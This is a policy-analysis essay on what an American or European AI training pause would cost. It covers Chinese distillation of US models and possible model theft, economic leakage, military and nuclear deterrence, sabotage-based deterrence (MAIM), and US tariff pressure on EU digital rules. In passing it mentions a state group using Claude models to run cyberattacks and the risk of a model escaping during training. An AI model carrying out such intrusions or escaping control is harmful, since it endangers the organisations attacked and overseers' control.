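Nobody has measured *s*. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that *s* matters more than the present gap, because the gap is a poor guide to what would happen if the United States slowed down. The paper divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, stolen secrets, training exercises bought from American suppliers and distillation from American models.

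The best-documented of these is distillation. Anthropic had already attributed 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and in June it attributed another 28.8 million to operators linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the total at 44.8 million or more, through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter controls on them.

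The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company gained. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, far fewer than to the others, yet DeepSeek made the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had tested by May. DeepSeek may have copied other American models, but it clearly has strong research of its own. SCSP itself warns that converging test scores cannot show how much distillation contributed.

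Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether copying can make up for the roughly tenfold disadvantage in computing power that many Chinese developers face. Its evidence on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is patchy but suggests that a company can reach similar broad capability with several times less computing power. One team transferred much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models. A version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 79.8 percent for R1, but a version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent.

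Distillation also has limits that better access would not remove. Models trained this way may do well on familiar tests but worse on other tasks. A model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of tasks, and the developer must pay for that training. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap without closing it.

Followers can copy ideas without access to the leader's model. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. SCSP reproduces a chart of the gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index. The gap falls from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, its counterpart to OpenAI's o1, then grows to 9 by November 2025. This fits a pattern in which followers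 catch up quickly after a new method spreads, then fall behind again because they have less computing power.

Laboratories that trail the leaders also learn methods from one another. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* describes how other Chinese laboratories build on the models that DeepSeek publishes and concentrate on the last stages of training. An American pause would not stop this sharing, so the other laboratories would still benefit from whatever DeepSeek discovered.

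China also does a lot of research. According to *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026), China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States granted 48,197. Patent counts are a weak measure of quality, and the same study finds that the United States keeps a clear advantage in language technology.

*America First*, a Substack essay, takes the optimistic view that an American slowdown might slow Chinese models almost as effectively as a treaty would. Its author admits that the case is speculative and rests mainly on "a few interesting tweets". Anthropic starts from a similar premise, attributing China's position to distillation and gaps in export controls, but argues for tighter controls, not a pause.

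The evidence suggests that if American developers halted, China's would probably keep advancing but more slowly, because they have considerable talent but rely heavily on copying the leader. If copying supplies between a quarter and four-fifths of their progress, a six-month American lead would last between seven and twelve months after a halt.

Theft could make this calculation irrelevant. Gan's model treats diffusion as a steady flow, but a spy who stole the leader's best AI system would close the whole gap at once. *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* predicts that China will probably steal American models and methods if very advanced AI arrives soon, because companies won't have adequate security by then. A country planning a pause would therefore need to secure its AI models before announcing the pause.

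### How slower growth adds up

Economic losses depend on how much AI adds to growth and for how long a country goes without it. If two economies start at the same size and the restrained one grows by 2 percent a year, a rival growing at rate *g* will be larger after *n* years by

[(1 + *g*)/1.02]^*n* − 1.

| Rival's annual growth | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
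| 3% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 8% | 25% | 113% |
| 30% | 27% | 107% | About 1,030% |

In the top row, even ten years of restraint would cost about as much as a deep recession, though the country might not recover from it. In the middle row, the rival's economy would be more than twice as large as the restrained country's after a decade. At 30 percent growth, it would be twice as large after three years, and few governments could maintain restraint for long.

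Economists have published forecasts that span this whole table. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), near the bottom, estimated that companies could profitably hand 4.6 percent of work to AI within ten years, cutting the cost of that work by 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI could raise American productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would open a gap of 16 percent in ten years.

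At the high end, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that AI able to replace most human labour could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. More AI workers could produce more chips and factories, which would support still more AI workers. They thought this plausible but said nobody should be highly confident of it, because regulation or shortages of other inputs might hold growth back.

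Acemoglu's estimate predates AI agents that can finish long programming jobs, so 4.6 percent is probably too low for the share of work AI could take over. Yet even if AI could take over five times as much work at the same saving, the gain would be about 3.3 percent in ten years. To reach the higher forecasts, AI would also have to speed up research or do most jobs from start to finish.

So far, AI's measured effects are much larger for individual workers than for whole economies. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports productivity gains of 14 to 50 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Studies of these gains usually follow people doing particular tasks, such as answering customers or writing code. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish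 workers and checked their pay and hours in official records. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, and the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours.

That study covered the models of 2023 and 2024, which were far weaker than today's. Companies also take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so small effects now don't rule out large ones later. For a pause of one or two years, though, the evidence supports the top row of the table. The economic case against such a pause depends mostly on what future AI might do.

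### Building AI and using it

In the table, a restrained country gives up all the growth that AI adds. A country that banned only the training of frontier models would lose much less, because its hospitals, banks and software companies could keep using existing models and import newer ones.

Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to the rival's growth, with four-fifths of that coming from using AI and one-fifth from building and selling it. After ten years, a country that gave up both would be about 10 percent behind, and one that gave up only building and selling would be about 2 percent behind. The four-fifths figure is invented, but most businesses would gain far more from using AI than they could earn by supplying it, as is true of electricity.

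Businesses already use foreign models on a large scale. Europeans rely mostly on American chatbots, and Chinese models have many customers abroad. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. American models accounted for 33 percent. The 66 percent figure overstates China's overall share of use because most Claude users, for instance, do not go through OpenRouter.

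Open weights make importing models even easier. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in late 2024 and stayed ahead through January 2026. Raschka's figures also show the Chinese models ahead in December.

Importing AI models helps a paused country least if it was in the lead, because at first no better models are on sale abroad. Its businesses would have to use existing models until a rival country produced better ones. They would then have to either buy from that rival or let their country fall behind in using AI as well as in developing it.

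Importing models may also defeat the purpose of the restraint. If a government bans the training of certain models because they could help someone make a biological weapon, a foreign model with the same ability is no safer. Banning training while allowing free imports works only when the danger comes mainly from development, such as a model escaping during training. Otherwise the government has to restrict use too, which costs more. A country that relies on imports also risks losing access if its supplier stops selling.

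At very high rates of growth, a country might not be able to use the best AI without building it. A company with AI that could do most research would have reason to keep it for itself and sell the results. An importing country would then get last year's models at a high price, or no models at all.

### What moves abroad

A country can lose more than the activity it restricts if companies, researchers and investors leave as well. Environmental rules provide the longest record of such leakage. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans compared similar European companies inside and outside the EU's carbon market and found that the market reduced emissions by about 10 percent between 2005 and 2012 without reducing profits or employment. However, the market put only mild pressure on companies, because permits were cheap for much of the period and the EU gave many away free to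 industries that might otherwise have left.

Stricter environmental rules have pushed production abroad. Rema Hanna found in 2010 that tighter American air-pollution rules led the multinational companies they covered to increase their foreign output by about 9 percent. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that after the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, battery recycling shifted to Mexico and more babies born near the Mexican plants had a low birth weight. The danger moved to a place with weaker protection, and a pause might similarly move AI research to less careful laboratories.

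AI development could move abroad faster than heavy industry in some ways and more slowly in others. A steel company that moves has to pay to ship its product back to its customers, whereas an AI company can serve them over the internet. But frontier training needs enormous data centres, which take time to build and need chips that only a few countries can buy freely. A company is unlikely to move because of a modest testing rule. It might move because of a long ban on training models, since it would lose its business if it stayed. Border measures can reduce the incentive to leave when the country has a market worth entering.

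When EU rules have made AI products harder to launch, companies have mostly delayed them. Google's Bard chatbot reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after its first release, once Google had answered questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months late, in 2025, and blamed EU competition law. Meta's AI assistant arrived about eighteen months late after a dispute over training on Europeans' posts. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 also barred companies based in the EU from using the versions that handle images.

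None of these delays came from AI safety rules, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI Act. They suggest that companies release products late in a large market, by months, rather than withhold them. Small developers may respond differently, because they can't afford lawyers. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, drove about a third of apps from Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps probably had little value, but others might have grown into European companies.

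Whole research programmes can leave a country that makes their products almost impossible to sell. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology business to North Carolina because European farmers, consumers and politicians did not want genetically modified crops. Europe kept its restrictions and could still import modified animal feed, but it lost researchers to the United States, which sold it the feed.

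Losing researchers could be the most damaging kind of leakage for a leading country, because those researchers would add to the follower's own research. In Gan's simple formula, doubling that research cuts the time needed to close a six-month lead from 12 months to about 8. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there, and that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. A pause would remove much of the reason to stay unless the laboratories kept researchers working on safety or on applications of existing models.

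Investment could leave a restrained country faster than people would. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that American private investment in AI reached 285.9 billion dollars in 2025, and that Anthropic alone raised 65 billion in one round in May 2026. Much of that money was invested in the expectation of better models. It might not go to Chinese companies, since the American and Chinese governments both restrict such investment, but it could go into other industries.

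Gan's paused leader recovers so strongly because its computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Private investors would have little reason to pay for that growth during a long pause, except to serve existing models to more customers. A government that wanted to be able to catch up later might have to buy the chips itself.

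## Military exposure to a rival that does not hold back

Voters may tolerate slower growth for years, but fear of a rival's armed forces could end a pause much sooner. In September 2026 Amodei argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects took the lead, he wrote, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not shown how a lead in AI would produce military domination. A drone also needs minerals, factories, trained units and transport to the battlefield, so the value of a lead depends on what the rival can do with it.

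### How a lead could become a threat

Cyberattacks require little besides a capable model, so a military advantage from AI would probably appear there first. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models to attack about thirty organisations. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The group did not need China to lead in AI, because it could use an American model. A state with a better model of its own would be more dangerous. The wide gap between American and Chinese models in hacking tests suggests that a lead in hacking might last longer than a lead in general ability.

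A restrained state with older models would find fewer flaws in its own software, unless a foreign supplier sold it access to newer models. Some protection needs no AI. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), recommends backup communications and "air gaps", which physically separate vital systems from outside networks. He adds that hacking can discourage aggression, because commanders who suspect an enemy is inside their systems cannot trust a complex operation to go to plan. But hacking has this effect only while both sides are vulnerable. A state that could secure its own networks and disable its enemy's would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while.

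AI also speeds up intelligence work and targeting. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI cutting the time for military decisions from days to minutes. Chinese missiles already endanger American forces in the western Pacific, and Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable those forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

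A restrained state can still hide from its rival, however. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report, treats hiding and finding as one of the contests that AI will affect. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable*, the report found that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. Cheap decoys and false signals can keep a much better-equipped searcher uncertain, and a restrained state can produce them without frontier AI.

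Software for military analysis spreads about as fast as the models behind it, but armed forces may be slow to use it. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that American procurement cannot keep up with how fast China and Russia adapt. A country could therefore have the best models and still be behind on the battlefield.

Small drones are easier to obtain than the best AI models. Scharre (2026) argues that the United States will not have the kind of long lead in drones and AI that it had in stealth and precision-guided weapons, and describes the recent conflict with Iran as its first experience of this new era. A country can benefit from drones without developing them. In 2020, drones bought from Turkey and Israel helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon expects better surveillance and firepower to favour defenders, because attackers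 have to cross open ground to take territory.

The number of weapons a military can field matters as much as their software, and Burdette recommends that the US military use AI in ways that take advantage of large numbers. China already makes most of the world's small drones, an advantage it would keep even if its models were a year behind. An American pause on frontier training would do little to change that, since a drone runs fairly small programs on its own chip. A ban on autonomous weapons could weaken the US military more. When jamming cuts the link to the operator, an autonomous drone can still attack, unlike one that must wait for human approval. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by excluding military systems.

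Faster weapons research would take longer to affect the balance of power, but could affect it most. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. Part of the evidence is the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent mostly on production and launches.

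These figures do not add up to a tenfold saving. If AI did all the research, administration and sales work for nothing, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To cut them to a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale thinks AI could make many components much cheaper, because their price mainly reflects design and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand. But people would still have to weld, assemble and launch the hardware.

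A restrained state might buy some of the resulting weapons from a friendly country. It could also copy designs, but it would need factories able to make the weapons.

### Whether a lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons limit what a stronger rival can demand. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is very hard to invade because of its nuclear forces. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which strength and skill decide the outcome. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can prevail if it cares more about the dispute.

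Some people think a lead in AI could end this protection and give one state a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Aschenbrenner, who wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI rapidly improved itself. In those months, AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and he expected the resulting military advantage to overcome even nuclear deterrents. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasize the pace of invention over any single superweapon. If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could keep fielding new weapons before its rivals had countered the last ones.

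Pimpale describes what such an attack might involve. Satellites with radar and lasers would search for submarines, and underwater drones would follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate warheads could be much smaller, which might reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack. The defender could build more missiles, but the attacker could counter them for less money if a 100,000-dollar interceptor could stop a million-dollar missile. Those prices are hypothetical, and interceptors currently cost far more than the missiles they are meant to stop.

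Sceptics reply that the attacker has to find almost everything at once. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed why this would be hard. Seawater blocks most radar, and navies can create false targets by playing submarine recordings underwater. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be disastrous.

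Suppose a country has six submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all six only 74 percent of the time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for how much a successful strike must be worth before an attacker would attempt it:

*V* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π,

where π is the chance of success, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of the attack itself. Leaving out *I*, a 74 percent chance means that victory must be worth more than a third of the damage from retaliation. If the attacker had a 99 percent chance against each submarine, it would destroy all six 94 percent of the time, and the threshold would fall to about 6 percent of *D*. That is still a very high price if *D* includes the loss of several cities. Nor could the attacker be sure of these percentages,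 because, as Fearon points out, nobody can test the whole operation in advance.

*Strategic Preemption* argues that an AI race lacks this safeguard, because the loser would have no credible second strike. But its model assumes that the winner dominates in every domain, which the sceptics dispute.

A country could also get around missile defence by delivering a nuclear bomb without a missile, for example by smuggling one into the attacker's territory beforehand. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them to attack airfields.

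The sceptics' case depends on defenders having time to adapt. Winter-Levy cites an analysis in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But Winter-Levy says the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s, so temporary gaps in a country's defences are possible. Lalwani accepts that a sudden leap in AI could change this assessment. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) illustrates how slowly defences change with the first Columbia-class missile submarine, which began construction in 2020 and should be finished in 2031. If a rival learned to track the existing submarines within two years, the United States could not replace them in time.

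The rival would also have to build a great deal, and other countries would see thousands of satellites and interceptors going into orbit. An attack on the networks that carry launch orders would need less new hardware and give less warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) finds that US work to modernise these networks has attracted less attention than new missiles and submarines. A restrained nuclear power would probably do better to spend money on securing its networks than on matching every advance in its rival's models.

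A lead of a few months is therefore unlikely to disarm a major nuclear power, unless AI improves so abruptly that those months equal years of ordinary research. But a mistaken fear of being disarmed could still end restraint. Karl Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI will affect stability more than its actual capabilities. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response to a foreign AGI.

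Fear could also make nuclear forces more dangerous. Pimpale expects worried states to allow less time for decisions and plan to launch missiles as soon as they detect an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that these states might delegate launch decisions to AI. A country could thus keep its AI pause by loosening the controls on its nuclear weapons, which would make it less safe overall.

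### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a rival came close to dominance, a state might secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then hack its data centres, and bomb them only as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states act when a large fleet of AI systems begins designing the next generation without human researchers. Under MAIM, states threaten to strike before a rival has attacked anyone, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack.

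A restrained state might be able to threaten a rival's AI projects without having frontier AI of its own. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that data centres are hard to put underground because they are large and hot, that most laboratories have weak security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of AI chips for months or years. If a rival believed the threat, it might avoid the most dangerous kinds of AI research, which would make a pause elsewhere safer.

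Several critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state has little reason to stop its AI project, because giving it up loses the state about as much as having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a determined rival by making it spend money on protection, and that a rival that carried on despite repeated warnings would reveal its intentions.

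Deciding when to strike would be difficult. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will struggle to see how far a rival's AI has advanced, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the proposed red lines unclear and hard to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no one has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But a blackout is obvious, whereas a laboratory might automate its research without outsiders noticing.

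In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough and may misread them.

Delay makes this problem worse. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, better security around the rival's project could eventually rule out secret sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving missile strikes as the only threat. A restrained state would therefore have its best chance of sabotaging the project without a war if it acted early, when it had the least evidence that the project was dangerous. By the time the evidence was good, the state might have to choose between accepting the rival's lead and bombing the rival's data centres. MAIM could protect a pause for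 a while, but a country that relied on it would have to be willing to start a war on uncertain evidence.

A leading country that pauses may also become less of a target. According to an OpenAI paper summarised in SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), if AI brings gradual benefits, a country that is behind would lose more from a war than from staying behind. If the benefits are sudden and decisive, it may feel it has to attack before it is too late. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that some states might even risk nuclear war to prevent a rival's lasting dominance. Bauschard likewise argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think its chance to act was running out, and might prompt it to move against Taiwan. An American pause would reduce that danger if China could tell that it was real. But if China then raced ahead, the United States would see its own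 chance to act running out.

Mazarr prefers mutual promises not to attack AI projects, along with dispersed data centres, stronger computer security and better preparation for disasters. His plan also requires the United States to keep investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind. The plan could accommodate slower development more easily than a full halt.

### A six-month gap and a three-year gap

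Suppose a country stops frontier training but keeps its existing models. A rival overtakes it, leading first by six months and later by three years.

The United States held a lead of about six months over China from 2023 to 2025 without gaining the ability to dictate terms. A lead of that length could matter more now, particularly in hacking, because models have become more capable. Even so, a rival would have little time to use it to build new factories or a fleet of satellites. The restrained country could repair urgent software flaws, buy drones and use the best models that foreign companies offered.

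A country three years behind in December 2026 would be using models from late 2023, before the first reasoning models appeared. Its defensive software might miss many flaws that its rival could find. The rival would also have had time to train its forces and start producing new weapons. A complete system for destroying another country's nuclear forces would probably take longer, but progress towards one might frighten the restrained country into resuming AI development. It could narrow the gap by importing newer models, unless the rival controlled the supply.

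| Restrained country | Rival six months ahead | Rival three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | More exposed to hacking, but still able to retaliate | Probably still able to retaliate, but less able to defend its allies |
| Ally of a nuclear power | Protected if the ally is willing to fight | Heavily dependent on the protector's AI and goodwill |
| Non-aligned state without nuclear weapons | Can still make an attack costly with bought weapons | Open to coercion if the rival wants something from it |

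The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either could probably survive a wider gap than its politicians assume if it protected its submarines, mobile launchers and command networks. Nuclear weapons would be less useful for defending other countries or territories. In Fearon's auction, China might bid higher than the United States over Taiwan, so an American pause that weakened conventional forces could endanger Taiwan long before it endangered American cities.

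Most EU members depend on the United States for protection through NATO, although France has its own nuclear weapons. A protector would probably accept an ally's ban on training frontier models, but it might object if the ally's rules kept AI out of shared targeting or command systems. It could then make adopting AI a condition of its help, much as the United States made port access for its ships a condition of protecting New Zealand. An ally next to a hostile neighbour would find that demand far harder to refuse than New Zealand did, or it might look for protection elsewhere. The Republic of Agora (2025) warns that countries such as Poland and Finland could seek nuclear weapons if they stopped trusting the American guarantee. If pressure over an AI rule weakened that trust, it could contribute to nuclear proliferation.

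Formal alliances can also fail. Armenia had a defence treaty with Russia in 2020, but Russia did not fight for Nagorno-Karabakh, which lay outside Armenia's recognised borders. A non-aligned state has even less reason to expect help. It can buy air defences, mines and drones, and use decoys to protect them, but it cannot threaten a much stronger attacker with unacceptable losses. It may still keep an AI pause for years if, like nineteenth-century Nepal, it has little that a powerful neighbour wants to take by force.

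## Trade threats against a country's technology rules

A state may threaten tariffs over another country's AI rules even if it would never go to war over them, most likely when the target is a large market such as the EU. Since February 2025, the United States has pressed the EU to loosen its digital laws, with less success than one might expect from the size of its threats.

### When a threatened country gives in

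Suppose a tariff would cost a country *L*, and dropping the disputed rule would cost it *C*, including any further demands that a concession would invite. If the chance of the tariff is *p* when the country keeps the rule and *q* when it drops it, giving in is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a tariff would cost a country 10 billion euros, and the rule it is meant to remove is worth 4 billion. If the government sees a 60 percent chance of the tariff and trusts that conceding would prevent it, conceding saves an expected 6 billion, so the government should concede. If it expects a 30 percent chance of the tariff even after conceding, conceding saves only 3 billion, so it should keep the rule. A state that keeps finding new grounds for tariffs therefore gives other governments less reason to concede.

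The effect of a tariff threat also depends on who bears the loss. Tariffs usually fall on exporters who have nothing to do with the disputed rule. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税* (冯, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes a trade specialist who considers this the most damaging feature of American tariff investigations, because it spreads the conflict beyond the original dispute. A winemaker facing a tariff has a strong reason to lobby for a concession, while the people whom an AI safety rule protects may not know it exists. But importers and consumers in the country that imposes the tariff pay part of it, so the targeted country may doubt that the tariff would last.

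The targeted country can also retaliate. The EU could put tariffs on American goods or use its 2023 anti-coercion law to restrict American services and investment, but a small country can threaten much less.

### How often economic pressure works

The best-known count of economic sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, joined by Barbara Oegg for the 2007 edition. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target moved and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. About a third of their 204 cases succeeded, as did about half of the cases where the sanctions sought a modest policy change.

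The political scientist Robert Pape objected in 1997 that even a success rate of one third was far too high. He accepted only five of the 40 successes in an earlier edition, which covered 115 cases. He argued that military force had decided 18 of the others and that the target had made no real concession in eight. He excluded six as ordinary trade disputes and found three impossible to judge. Leaving out trade disputes made sense because he was asking whether sanctions can replace war. But a fight over AI rules is much closer to a trade dispute than to a war, so his figure of under 5 percent is a poor guide here.

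Both counts consist mainly of sanctions that governments imposed, not ones they only threatened. A government that intends to concede has good reason to do so before the tariffs start, so stubborn targets are overrepresented among the cases where sanctions were imposed. Daniel Drezner tested this in "The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion" (2003) and found that many disputes ended at the threat stage, with larger concessions than in cases where sanctions followed. His study still leaves out the rules that governments never propose because they expect a threat.

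The most relevant evidence comes from Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and retaliate with tariffs or other restrictions. Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Ann Elliott studied 72 Section 301 cases in *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy* (1994) and judged that the United States had achieved at least part of its aim in about half. The United States did better against countries that depended heavily on the American market.

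### The American campaign against EU digital rules

American officials often complain about European digital regulation as a whole, but they have pressed hardest on competition rules and taxes, which have little to do with AI safety.

| Measure | What it does | Main American pressure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Sets safety and transparency rules for AI | Criticism and lobbying | High-risk rules postponed, other duties in force |
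| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | Stops the largest platforms from favouring their own services | Threats of a Section 301 case and continued steel tariffs | In force, with a new fine for Google in July 2026 |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Makes platforms deal with illegal content and other risks | Tariff threats and visa bans | In force, with a fine for X in December 2025 |
| National digital services taxes | Tax large digital companies' revenue | Threats of 100 percent tariffs | France still had its tax in July 2026 |

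In July 2025 Trump and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed on a 15 percent ceiling for American tariffs on most EU goods. The EU did not change the DMA or the DSA in return. That September the Commission fined Google about 3.5 billion dollars under its ordinary competition law. It had delayed the decision for several days after the EU's trade commissioner objected to the timing. Trump responded by threatening a Section 301 investigation, as Fortnam (2025) reported in *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*.

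In December 2025 the USTR named European companies that had long enjoyed access to the American market, including the software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral. It warned that American law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The same month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

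Early in 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the largest of Trump's tariffs, which he had imposed under emergency powers. The administration then relied more on Section 301, which requires an investigation before any tariff. It also tried talks with the EU. In April the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". His remark appears in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank that wants the EU to change the law.

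In June Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine unless France dropped its digital tax. He made a similar threat against any EU country planning a new digital tax, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. The EU meanwhile gave final approval to its side of the 2025 trade deal but added safeguards, according to Law360's *EU Implements US Trade Deal, With Safeguards*.

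*US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 21 July 2026) describes a request from members of Congress for a Section 301 case against the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) and Digital Services Act. On 23 July the European Commission fined Google 890 million euros under the DMA for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside its app store. US Trade Representative Greer said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026).

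Trump went further on 24 July, announcing an immediate Section 301 investigation. He said the penalties against American companies "will be entirely reversed" and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). ITIF (2026) supported the move but acknowledged that the move's backers had hoped an investigation alone would deter the EU.

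The threats did not stop the fine, though they may have affected its size. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and 890 million euros is about 0.3 percent of the 2024 turnover of Google's parent company. The Commission may have thought that sum proportionate, or it may have been trying to enforce the law without provoking a larger tariff.

### What has followed the July announcement

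A president's announcement does not start a Section 301 case. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, explains that the USTR would still have to publish a notice, define the scope, take comments and usually hold hearings. It had not done so by 27 July. When the USTR opened a case on German drug prices that summer, it asked Germany for consultations and set dates for comments and a hearing. The USTR appears not to have published such a notice for the digital case by early December.

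Instead, the administration pressed the EU in August to relax laws that hold large companies responsible for environmental and human rights abuses in their supply chains. The EU had already narrowed those laws under pressure from businesses, but the United States said the changes did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

In October Politico reported that the United States would not lower tariffs on European steel and some other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). In an extract posted by the digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that the Commission had passed the warning on to member governments. The United States can carry out this threat more easily than it could impose a new tariff, because it only has to leave existing tariffs in place.

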